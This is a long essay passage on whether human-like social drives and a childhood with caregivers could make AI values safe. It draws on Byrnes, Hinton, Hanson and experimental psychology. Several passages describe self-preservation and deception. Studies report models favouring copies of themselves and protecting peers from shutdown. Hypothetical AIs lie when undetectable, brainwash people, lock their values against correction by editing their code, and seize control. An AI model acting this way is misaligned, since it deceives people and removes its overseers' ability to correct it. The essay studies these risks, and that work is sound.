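In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a world of "ems", simulations of particular people's brains that can be copied. He expects employers to make huge numbers of copies of a few hundred very productive people, and the copies of each person to form a clan whose members trust one another more than outsiders. Many ems would do a few hours' work and then end. Hanson thinks they would see this less as dying than as forgetting an afternoon, since another copy with nearly the same memories would carry on.

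Hanson's ems start with a person's learned values as well as her drives, so they already care about things that a copy can continue. The AI in Byrnes's proposal would start with only the drives. Hanson also argues that clans whose members minded ending would lose work to clans whose members didn't. Carl Shulman similarly suggested in 2010 that competition would favour groups of copies that sacrifice individual members for shared aims, as worker bees die for the hive. Hamilton's rule might then apply after all, to whichever AIs people or other AIs chose to copy. Such selection would act on the drives themselves, so the resulting AIs might no longer have the human set.

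In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that a digital population could grow as fast as people could build computers for it. Humans evolved to love their children in conditions where each child needed years of care, which limited how many a person could have. An AI that felt the same way about its copies could make another in minutes, and each copy would want to make more.

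Some language models seem to favour versions of themselves. In Hao and Ho's experiment, models that identified with something copyable approved of an unnecessary copy of themselves 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% before the training. Migliarini and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, over itself in 89% of trials, but chose a rival company's better-scoring model in only 27%. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight models also acted to protect other AIs from shutdown. Fortune (2026) describes one possible explanation, that the models learned this from human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers. But a copy needn't care about other copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that an agent's goals might be *indexical*, meaning they refer to this particular agent, in the way that a copy of somebody who wants to be rich would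 want to be rich itself.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the argument he made at a Las Vegas conference. He expects AIs to become more intelligent than people and to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he doesn't think people could dominate them for long. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He says most AIs with this maternal instinct wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want us to die.

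The last step is reasonable, since a mother who loves her son wouldn't take a pill that made her stop loving him. But this only explains why the instinct might last once an AI had it. Hinton has said he doesn't know how to build the instinct into an AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, repeats the proposal without adding a method.

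*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) includes an objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the instinct will appear after training on stories about mothers, but less so for Byrnes's approach, which would try to reproduce what the chemistry does. Adoptive parents love their children without pregnancy or birth, so at least some of the biology is unnecessary.

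Boran calls the idea sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female, and she doubts that a single maternal instinct exists. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy gives reason for that doubt in *Mother Nature* (1999), which describes mothers in many societies who abandoned newborns they couldn't support. If mothers' love depends this much on circumstances, copying the drive into an AI wouldn't guarantee love.

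Mothers also favour their own children. A mother who would die for her daughter may not give up much for a child in another country, and she may fight other parents for a place at a good school. To care for humanity in this way, an AI would have to regard several billion people as its children, most of them adults who don't look, smell or cry like babies. It might more easily see the systems it helped to build as its children. When Hao and Ho let models choose how to train a successor, those that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it a continuation of themselves 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 4% for untrained models. Most of the untrained models instead chose a successor that followed its human operator.

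A baby can get his mother out of bed at night, but even a perfect mother decides what he eats and where he lives, and she expects him to grow up. People in the care of a superintelligent mother might never grow up enough for her to let them decide for themselves. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, makes a similar point in calling for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

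### How much time is left

Many human choices depend on how long people expect to live. Helene Fung, Laura Carstensen and Antje Lutz (1999) asked people to imagine a free half-hour that they could spend with a close relative, the writer of a book they had just read, or a new acquaintance they had a lot in common with. Older Americans preferred the relative more than younger ones did, but this preference disappeared when they imagined that a medical advance would give them another twenty healthy years.

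The effect also worked in reverse. Young people in Hong Kong who imagined that they would soon emigrate alone preferred familiar company, as older people did. A similar shift appeared without prompting shortly before Britain handed Hong Kong back to China in 1997, when many residents felt that an era was ending. Carstensen proposes that people with plenty of time seek information and new contacts, which may be useful later, while people with little time seek emotional closeness now.

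Imagining a phone call from a doctor can't have changed the participants' innate drives, so the same drives can produce different social goals when only the expected future differs. An AI that expected to run for centuries might keep preferring new acquaintances and never develop the loyalties people form in old age. That is a large extrapolation, because the participants were choosing how to spend half an hour and imagined twenty extra years, not an endless life. An AI that identified with a single conversation might behave like someone with very little time left, even if its weights lasted forever.

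A long horizon has another effect, which depends on the discount on later rewards (γ in the earlier formulas). Suppose an AI can either keep a promise to a friend or break it to gain some computing power. If it keeps the promise, her goodwill brings it a reward of 2 a day for the fifty years she has left. The computing power brings 1 a day forever. The table gives the total value of each option for two daily discounts.

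| γ | Friend's goodwill | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.99999 | About 33,000 | 100,000 |

An AI that cares mostly about the next few months keeps its promise. One that cares about the next few centuries breaks it, although both get the same rewards from friends and computers. For human beings, friends and possessions last about equally long. For an AI that doesn't age, every human friend is temporary, while land, money and computers needn't be. (An AI that thought much faster than people would fit even more planning into each friend's lifetime.)

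The numbers are invented, and the result changes if the friend's children inherit her goodwill or if a broken promise permanently ruins the AI's reputation with everybody else. A long future gives people a reason to protect their reputations, and it could do the same for an AI. Developers could also choose a lower γ, which would make the AI care less about distant gains in computing power, but also less about a reputation that takes decades to benefit it.

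## Would human-like values last in an AI with far more power than people?

Most people live among others who can find out what they did and punish them for it. A colleague who catches you lying can stop trusting you, and a neighbour can tell the other neighbours. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might have nobody around it who could do this. If people's honesty and kindness partly depend on living among equals, an AI with copied human drives might learn those values while it was weak and lose them once it was strong.

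Steven Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he presents the problem as a debate between a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other.

### Honesty and the risk of exposure

The pessimist starts with the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige. He thinks the theory is overstated, but that prestige is sometimes a very important motive. An AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

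The pessimist's second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He imagines this only because it could happen. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and then nothing would stop it from lying. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can make people cooperate when they are about equally powerful and can shame one another, but it won't make an AI kind to people who can't shame it.

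The optimist replies that Byrnes has misread his own feelings. Byrnes dreads being exposed as a liar even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, but he happily annoys people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. On this view, he fears failing to be honest and correct, even in private, because he takes pride in being both. People also try to live up to figures they can't brainwash, such as Jesus or a cartoon character.

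Suppose an AI faces a penalty of 100 if its lie is exposed, and pride in its honesty adds a penalty of 5 for any lie, whether or not anyone finds out.

| Gain from the lie | Chance of exposure | Total with fear of exposure only | Total with fear and pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −9 | −14 |
| 1 | 2% | −1 | −6 |
| 1 | 0% | +1 | −4 |
| 50 | 0% | +50 | +45 |

With fear alone, the AI lies once the chance of exposure drops below 1%. Pride prevents small lies even when exposure is impossible, but it isn't enough when the gain is 50. Power reduces the risk of lying and also increases the gain, since an AI that can fool a government has more to win than one that can fool a shopkeeper. To stay honest, the AI would need pride that grows with the size of the lie or rules out some plans altogether.

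### An imagined judge

Byrnes describes how pride might rule out a plan in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have Hugh's praise. Alex is sure he could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex has to judge the plan before carrying it out, and he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he probably drops it, though Byrnes allows that other motives might win. An AI with this kind of pride would likewise reject a plan to brainwash people, because it would judge the plan by how they would react before the brainwashing.

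A commenter on that essay objects that nothing will correct the imagined Hugh if he starts approving of the wrong things. The commenter also suspects that some people do good partly because of limits an AI wouldn't share, such as limited intelligence. Byrnes replies that he isn't offering a finished plan. For his purposes, it is enough that some people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will ever know, because this means a brain can work that way.

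The pessimist shares the first worry. Pride may last for a while by itself, but it may eventually need real approval and real exposure to sustain it. The optimist suggests that engineers might find and adjust whatever causes this need.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only with the right setup. He has in mind his desire-first route, in which an AI comes to value honesty through its own dislike of confusion.

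### Giving to someone who can't refuse

Economists study a very small version of absolute power in the *dictator game*, where one player divides some money with a stranger who has to accept the result. Christoph Engel's 2011 analysis of more than a hundred papers found that dictators give about 28% on average. In the ultimatum game, where the stranger can refuse, students in industrialised countries offer an average of 40% to 45%. So people give less to someone who can't punish them by refusing, but most still give something.

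Small changes to the dictator game can greatly reduce giving. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in the 1990s that giving fell by about half when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. In an experiment by John List, far fewer people gave when they could also take money from the other player. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found that this option also reduces giving across studies. A very powerful AI would nearly always have the option to take.

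Players in a laboratory also know that someone is studying them. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this problem by testing people at a bus stop in Las Vegas. A man who said he was late for a ride to the airport gave each person $20 in casino chips while another stranger stood nearby on the phone. Decision Science News reports that nobody shared any of it with the second stranger. But in a different field experiment, *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) found a great deal of generosity among people who didn't know they were in a study. Sharing a windfall with a man on the phone is also an odd thing to do, so custom may explain the Las Vegas result better than selfishness does.

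Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. On average, staff tried to return 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Cohn's team thinks this is because people don't want to see themselves as thieves, which is close to the optimist's explanation. But some staff may have worried that a colleague would notice if they kept a wallet.

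Being watched makes people only slightly more generous on average, which suggests that their goodness doesn't depend mainly on an audience. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects and found an average correlation of 0.14 between being observed and behaving generously, or about 2% of the variation in generosity. The effect was stronger when the observers' opinion could affect what happened to the participant. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, found that players deciding how much money to give away gave about as much whether or not the recipient would learn of their decision. Still, everyone in these studies had spent years among people who could reward or punish them, and a brief period of privacy wouldn't undo the habits they had formed.

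People can also act selfishly and still think well of themselves. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue that people mostly look after themselves as long as they can appear fair, even in their own eyes. In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), about three-quarters of participants gave up $1 so that a stranger would get $5 instead of $1. In another version, participants had to click a button to find out what the stranger would get. Many didn't click, and when taking the extra dollar would cost the stranger money, most participants took it. An AI could similarly harm people and still feel proud of itself if it avoided learning how its plans affected them.

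### Does power change people?

Laboratory experiments that try to make people feel powerful have produced unreliable results. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some students to write about having power over someone, and others about someone having power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the second. This suggested that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with far more people and didn't find the effect. A study of 42 people found that standing in an expansive pose raised testosterone and the appetite for risk, but Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people and found neither effect.

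Having power is quite different from remembering a time when you had it. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much real money they and their followers received. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. They did this more often when they had more followers or more options. Honest people did it less at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time.

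*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found that people who saw being moral as an important part of who they were acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, while other people acted more selfishly. This is more encouraging for Byrnes, because it fits his view that the right kind of pride can survive power but doesn't arise automatically. But Bendahan's experiment is closer to an AI's situation, because the leaders had actual control over other people's money and kept it over many decisions.

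### Rulers and slave owners

The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, as a powerful person who stayed "pretty sane and humble." His case doesn't show that good values survive without checks, because he had to win elections and his government detained opponents without trial.

Leopold II is a more useful case because he ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, where he shared power with a parliament, he signed a law limiting child labour. In the Congo Free State, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, his agents took hostages and killed people to make villagers gather rubber. He had the same innate drives in both places. Unchecked power may not fully explain the difference, because Leopold also held racist beliefs about Africans and never visited the Congo, so he never had to watch its people suffer.

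Rulers are also unusual people, since gaining and keeping absolute power often takes ruthlessness. Slave owners were more ordinary. Nearly 400,000 Americans owned slaves in 1860, many of them through inheritance, and the law gave them almost complete power over people they saw every day. Most of them kept that power. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) points out that before the 18th century almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffering, though the slaves themselves presumably did. An owner could take great pride in his honour while owning slaves, because he wanted the respect of other free people. An AI could be just as proud of its character and still treat humans badly if it mainly wanted the respect of other AIs.

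### Pleasure and what people choose

Power makes Sympathy Reward more dangerous too. An AI with only this reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and a powerful one could make them feel it against their will. Byrnes expects it to seek control because that would help it increase pleasure, and it might eventually kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. He thinks the vast majority of people would reject such a future. Some want an ordinary life, others want to become something quite different, and he would like both groups to get what they want.

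Suppose Mara wants to spend the winter writing a difficult novel, and an AI could give her a drug that would feel much better. Sympathy Reward would push the AI towards giving her the drug. Approval Reward would make it consider what Mara thinks of the plan today, while she can still object, and the AI might also take pride in respecting people's choices. On Byrnes's account, this pride protects her, because an AI that only wanted her approval would be satisfied if the drug made her grateful.

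The pessimist fears that the pursuit of pleasure will gradually prevail, because even an AI that respected social norms could nudge them over many years until people accepted the drug. The optimist answers that an AI with enough foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AI could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes that this drift isn't inevitable but could still happen.

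### Should an AI keep learning what is good?

Even a well-balanced AI would need a way to keep telling good from bad as the world changed. Byrnes describes a dilemma about the signals that teach it the difference. Suppose human praise marks an action as good. If the AI keeps learning from praise, it may eventually discover that it can get more by kidnapping people's families and demanding compliments. If engineers stop this learning early, the AI won't discover this, but what it has already learned may lose its meaning.

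For example, engineers might find the AI's concept of "human flourishing" and permanently mark it as good. Later somebody invents a way to merge two people's minds. Merging fits some parts of the concept, such as closeness and knowledge, but conflicts with independence. A person unsure about merging would imagine various cases and notice how she felt about them, consulting her innate drives each time. An AI without such drives couldn't do that. It might form a preference more or less at random, or replace the old concept with new ones it didn't care about. This is a good reason to copy human drives, if engineers can. The reader who raised slavery is less sure those drives are necessary, since models such as Claude already reason about unfamiliar cases using what they learned in training.

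Byrnes thinks the brain avoids part of the dilemma by learning only at certain times. On his theory, the circuit that recognises other people learns only when people are present, so we don't gradually learn that we can betray absent friends without feeling bad. He imagines an omnipotent being who offers to buy his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. Nobody will ever know, but he refuses because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. This limit on learning is the best mechanism he offers for kindness that doesn't depend on the risk of being found out. Its drawback is that similar circuits can keep someone afraid of harmless spiders for life.

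### Fixed values or free ones

A second dilemma is whether developers should permanently fix the AI's values, such as its belief that torture is bad. If they don't, they can't be sure what it will want after years of new technology and ideas, but if they do, they might also make their own moral mistakes permanent. Engineers who fixed an AI's values in 1700 might have built one that defended slavery forever. A fixed rule can also fail in situations its developers never imagined, for instance if nobody can agree on what counts as torturing a simulated mind.

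Byrnes dislikes both options in both dilemmas. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let the AI keep learning and leave its values free to change, since humanity already lives that way. He also leans toward trusting the AI to protect the values it cares about. But human values changed over centuries, among many people who could argue with and restrain one another. The values of a single AI that thought a thousand times faster could change much more quickly, with nobody able to stop it.

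An AI might also prevent its own values from changing. It could avoid experiences that would change them, much as someone who wants to be fit hides the Oreos, or edit its own code to set the learning rate for its desires to zero. Byrnes expects an AI that cares about the distant future to do this by default. He compares it to a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament, who would refuse a meditation course that left him content with the world as it is. Locking in values this way isn't inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their desires as a sign of growing wiser.

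Much would depend on when an AI learned to edit itself. If it already had good values, it could protect them from later corruption, but if it didn't have them yet, it could protect its faults from correction. Byrnes thinks an AI built according to his plans would choose to keep its good values when it modified itself, but he adds that he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

### Intelligence and goodness

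Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out how to be good. Byrnes sees no obvious sign that intelligence has this effect in humans. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all accounts kind, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for racist theories of intelligence. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle and colleagues, 2013) found no consistent relationship between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or a tendency to manipulate others. This finding gives no reason to expect a more intelligent system to be either more malicious or kinder, and nobody knows whether the pattern would continue far beyond human intelligence.

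Intelligence does seem to help people cooperate when cooperation benefits them. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had groups play a game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. More intelligent groups cooperated more when partners were likely to meet again many times, but not when the game would probably end soon. They were better at foreseeing that exploiting a partner now would hurt them later. An AI with nothing to fear from people would face no such harm from exploiting them.

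## Could an AI be given a childhood with caregivers?

Children learn many of their values from adults who are much stronger than they are. An AI would probably be weaker than humans at first too, and researchers have often suggested using that time to raise it like a child. Some would rely on upbringing alone, while others would build in human social drives before providing caregivers.

### From child machines to robots

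In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) recounts that he divided the work into a child programme and an education process, and saw reward and punishment as only part of the education. He wasn't worried that the machine might lack legs or eyes, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had learned a great deal once she and her teacher could communicate in both directions. Turing hoped the child programme would be fairly easy to write, because he imagined a child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

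Robot builders took up the idea in the 1990s. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Cog, a humanoid torso that they hoped would develop intelligence as babies do, by handling objects and interacting with people. Cog learned to reach towards things it saw and to poke them to find out how they moved. Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built Kismet, a robotic head with drives for company, toys and rest. Kismet looked sad if nobody played with it and drew back if somebody waved a toy too close, so visitors tended to treat it like a baby. But Breazeal had programmed the drives and expressions by hand, and Kismet did not develop as a child does. The iCub, a European robot the size of a small child, has since learned to grasp things and connect words with objects.

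Robots can learn faster from teachers who behave like good parents. *Less is More* (2025) describes an experiment in which a caregiver taught a robot to point. The caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter with each success, and the robot learned sooner than with a caregiver who was strict from the start. In another experiment, the robot had internal needs such as hunger, and its feedback depended on which need the right object had satisfied. It learned words faster than a robot without this arrangement. This experiment combined a drive with a caregiver, but the robot learned only vocabulary.

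Around 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a virtual preschool, where a young AI would control a character in a simulated classroom, build with blocks and talk to teachers. This was mainly a plan for teaching and testing a general AI that didn't exist yet.

None of these machines is known to have developed moral values. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* (2024) comes closer by proposing to teach robots helpful behaviour in stages and simulating how learning one such behaviour carries over to another. It describes a good robot as domesticated, drawing on the theory that humans domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive people. But a robot, like Belyaev's foxes, could become friendly without caring about people's welfare.

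### Recent projects

In January 2024 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence unveiled Tong Tong, a virtual girl. *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) quotes the claim that she has a value system like that of a child of three or four. *World's first AI child presented at AI technology exhibition in Beijing* (Asia-Plus, 2024) reports that, when programmed to like things tidy, she would straighten a crooked picture frame and find a stool if the frame was too high. Finding the stool demonstrates planning well, but a programmer gave her the liking for tidiness.

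Other groups are working on the infant's body and surroundings. *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated baby that learned to touch its own body and watch its hands. It was rewarded for curiosity and had no caregiver. Vaculinova and Hoffmann point out in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026) that such simulations usually leave the caregiver out. They recorded an actor holding and stroking a newborn-sized doll, then replayed her movements with a simulated woman and baby. The baby's roughly 3,000 touch sensors register whether each contact comes from the caregiver, its own body or the surroundings. But the baby is limp and doesn't learn yet, and the longest recording lasts 40 seconds.

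Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose giving language models something like a childhood by rewriting their training text. The model would read a first-person account by someone who has just opened *Moby Dick*, rather than the bare text of the novel. It would learn about kindness from a conversation between the narrator and a grandfather, and simple lessons would come before difficult moral dilemmas. The paper reports no experiment, but Kutasov and colleagues found that what a model had read before reward training still affected it afterwards.

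Aydin and colleagues argue that people acquire empathy and trust by taking part in social life, not by watching it. Yet their model would still be learning to predict a script in which someone else had written both sides of the conversation, so the grandfather would never respond to anything the model did.

Drechsler and Plump would add explicit rules that a program can check throughout this upbringing. For example, if an attacker asks where somebody is hiding, telling the truth would endanger a life. Their program ranks protecting life above truthfulness, so it prefers the lie but still records it as a violation. If two actions break equally important rules, it reports a tie, which teachers could use for another lesson. The program doesn't solve the problem of symbol grounding, because something else has to determine that a life is in danger or that a remark is manipulative.

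### Why loving parents aren't enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* is the best-known objection to raising an AI in a loving family. The title comes from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's crew finds a lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids. They detach the lever and take it to their own ship, where it also works. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to.

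Yudkowsky also gives the example of an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. The animal responds to the cold this way only because it has genes for growing a coat and further genes for sensing cold and connecting the two. A child likewise responds to a parent's kindness because evolution built that response. An AI that only wanted paperclips would still only want paperclips after a happy childhood.

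The example of the two communities shows the same thing. Suppose approval is worth w to a learner instead of always being worth 1. After n occasions, the average reward it expects from sharing is

Q = wp[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ].

Parents can raise p by approving more often and n by giving more lessons, but they can't change w, which is part of the reward function. If w is zero, Q stays at zero no matter how much they approve or teach. Consistent with this, chimpanzees and wolves raised in human homes still grew up to behave like chimpanzees and wolves.

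This defeats any plan that relies on upbringing alone, including Turing's if his notebook really was blank, but not a plan that first makes w greater than zero. In 2017 David Jilk and three co-authors proposed building an AGI modelled on the brain, with basic drives that promote social interaction, and raising it in a caring setting. Jilk later argued in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* that people know far more about bringing up children than about how an entirely alien mind develops. He also thinks an AI raised this way would be more likely to see itself as continuous with humanity. He accepts that nobody could choose its adult goals, but hopes that preserving humanity would be one of them.

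One of the 2017 co-authors has since lost confidence in the paper's optimistic conclusion. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* and the discussion below it give two reasons. Human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so an AI probably won't have them. And people with those instincts behave well mainly within their usual society, which an AI wouldn't share.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments applies to the combined plan. He thinks it would be easier to program an AI to be kind regardless of its upbringing, because a response that depends on the environment takes more machinery than one that doesn't. He is right about a trait like growing a fur coat. But a brain-like AGI would start with no concept of a person or of harm, and nobody knows how to write a rule about concepts the system hasn't formed yet. Its kindness would have to depend on experience to some extent, though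 perhaps much less than a child's does.

### How long would it take?

Steven Byrnes thinks that growing up in a loving human family would probably work for an AI with suitable social drives. He doubts that it is necessary, practical or the best option, mainly because people are slow.

At a thousand times human speed, an AI could get through twenty years of experience in about 7 days, but its caregivers can't speed up. If the childhood includes 5,000 hours of live human contact, that contact takes about 208 days (5,000/24), even with caregivers working in shifts around the clock. Spread over twenty years, 5,000 hours is only about 41 minutes a day.

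Developers would probably also need several attempts. Ten childhoods with live contact would take nearly six years, while a competitor who skipped the contact could run ten in about ten weeks. Byrnes fears that careful teams would fall behind teams that had convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that caregivers were unnecessary.

The difference in speed would also disrupt the AI's contact with its caregivers. If a caregiver took two seconds to answer, an AI running at full speed would wait the equivalent of 33 minutes. The robot research in *Less is More* found that language learning depended heavily on how promptly a caregiver responded. Engineers could slow the AI down or pause it while the caregiver was thinking, but this wouldn't shorten the 208 days.

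### Sharing a childhood among copies

Byrnes suggests that several copies of the AI could each talk to a different person at the same time, and engineers could then merge what the copies learned.

| Copies | Live contact for each copy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 hours | 208 days |
| 10 | 500 hours | 21 days |
| 100 | 50 hours | 2 days |

He thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much as the same conversations in sequence, especially if they covered different topics. But merging is difficult. Suppose a single AI begins by expecting nothing from sharing, has a learning rate of 0.1, and gets approval worth 1 ten times in a row. Its expectation rises to 0.65. If ten copies each get approval once, each reaches 0.1. Averaging them gives 0.1, as if the AI had shared only once. Adding their changes gives 1.0, which is too much, and with twenty copies it would give 2.0, twice the largest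 reward that sharing can bring. Engineers could find a better rule for this example, but reconciling changes across a whole brain would be much harder.

Some lessons also depend on events happening in a particular order. A girl who breaks a promise to her aunt on Monday may find by Friday that her aunt no longer trusts her, and then spend a month regaining that trust. A hundred copies of the AI with 50 hours each would have little time to learn this way. After the copies were merged, the AI would remember a hundred short acquaintances but no parent, somewhat like a child from the Bucharest institutions.

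### Learning by watching

Byrnes suspects that an AI could do without most live contact with caregivers. He thinks people in Western countries overestimate how much children need explicit teaching, and he cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that such teaching is rare in most cultures. Children can learn a lot by watching adults, guessing what they will do next and later practising what they saw. An AI could watch videos of people at high speed, and programmers could label which characters it should admire.

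Very young children don't learn language well from recordings. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) found that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from speakers who played with them, but not from recordings of the same speakers. In a later experiment by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014), toddlers learned new verbs from a live video call but not from a recording. The toddlers evidently needed someone who responded to them, though not someone in the same room. An AI needn't have this limitation, since language models learned many languages from text without anyone responding to them.

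Live contact might affect what an AI comes to care about more than it affects the AI's vocabulary. Byrnes would still keep some live conversation, because videos can't provide Approval Reward. An AI raised on videos would have seen thousands of apologies without ever hurting anyone or needing to apologise. It might also learn a distorted picture of people, because people film weddings more often than ordinary afternoons with a sick parent, and much of the grief on film is acted.

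### After the AI leaves home

Byrnes expects that caregivers could shape how a brain-like AGI behaves at first, but that their influence may fade because the AGI would keep learning after its release. Similarly, a daughter who has left home may find after years in a distant city that other habits suit her better than the ones her parents taught her. As a starting point, Byrnes suggests mostly ignoring the AGI's childhood and assuming that it will settle into whatever fits its reward function and the world it meets. Minai recommends teaching values in stages, but accepts that those values may fail under stress or bad influence.

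Byrnes considers this starting point too simple. People who grow up in very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life. They might all drift towards whatever suited them if they had unlimited time to try other cultures, but an AI may do something irreversible long before that. It could also edit its own code to lock in the desires it had as a child. Its childhood could also be far stranger than any human one, and affect it in equally strange ways.

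The update rule suggests a further reason. Suppose one AI leaves its childhood expecting a reward of 0.9 from sharing and another expects 0.2. Both expect 0.5 from keeping things for themselves, and both enter a world where people approve of sharing 80% of the time. The first AI shares, and its expectation settles at around 0.8. The second never shares, so it never learns that people usually approve. If something made them both share 20 times, the average gap between their expectations would shrink from 0.7 to about 0.09. Otherwise, the difference left by their childhoods could last forever, even though neither AI stopped learning.

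Some writers want caregivers to deliberately give up control of the AI. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, points out that parents have always had to raise independent children who share their values but can also change or reject them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends starting with strong guidance, then handing over decisions one area at a time and negotiating the AI's goals with it. Giving up control works in families partly because a rebellious teenager isn't much more powerful than her neighbours. A caregiver who gave up control of a superintelligent AI too early might be unable to correct the mistake.

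Caregivers could also teach the wrong lesson by example. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) notes that good caregivers often override people's wishes for their own good, and that AIs may eventually take care of us. An AI that had learned this from its upbringing might feel entitled to give Mara the drug instead of letting her write her novel. Human parents expect to stop overriding their children once they grow up, but a much more capable AI might never think of people as grown up.

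### The ethics of raising and discarding a learner

A conscious AI with human social drives could be lonely or frightened during its childhood. Byrnes suspects that brain-like AGIs would be conscious even if developers tried to prevent it, though he knows that others disagree. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people should avoid creating such a being, because they can't undo its birth.

Turing wanted to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. If childhoods ran at a thousand times human speed, without live human contact, a laboratory could finish 50 twenty-year childhoods in a year, one after another. Together they would contain 1,000 years of experience, most of it belonging to learners that the laboratory then discarded.

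The most useful experiments might also be the most cruel. Developers would want to compare AIs raised with caregivers to AIs raised without them, to find out which parts of an upbringing matter. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied children who were already in institutions, but AI developers would have to create the neglected group themselves. They would also have to deceive the AIs they had raised well, since the obvious way to learn whether an AI would betray its caregivers is to stage an opportunity for it to do so. An AI that discovered the deception might have good reason to trust its developers less.

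If every copy were saved, a learner could be restarted later, but a copy that nobody restarts is hardly better off than a deleted one. Restarting an AI from an earlier point also erases any friendships it made after that point.

The caregivers would become attached too. Gopnik recommends Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, in which people raise digital beings and struggle over when to let them make their own decisions. Someone who had spent hundreds of hours raising an AI might hide a fault that would get it deleted, so developers would need other people to test it.

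## How human-like do an AI's values need to be?

Suppose engineers gave an AI human drives and raised it in a data centre, where they could read all its thoughts. It might learn to value honesty, friendship and people's welfare much as we do, but not privacy, because it never had any. This would be a nuisance if the AI worked as a tax accountant, but its clients could complain or switch it off. An AI that ran the world might abolish privacy permanently.

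The closer an AI's values have to be to human values, the more an unusual upbringing matters. If a rough likeness is enough, developers can ignore many of the differences between an AI's life and ours. If the match has to be nearly exact, any of those differences could prevent it, and even growing up in a different human country might.

### Why a near miss might be fatal

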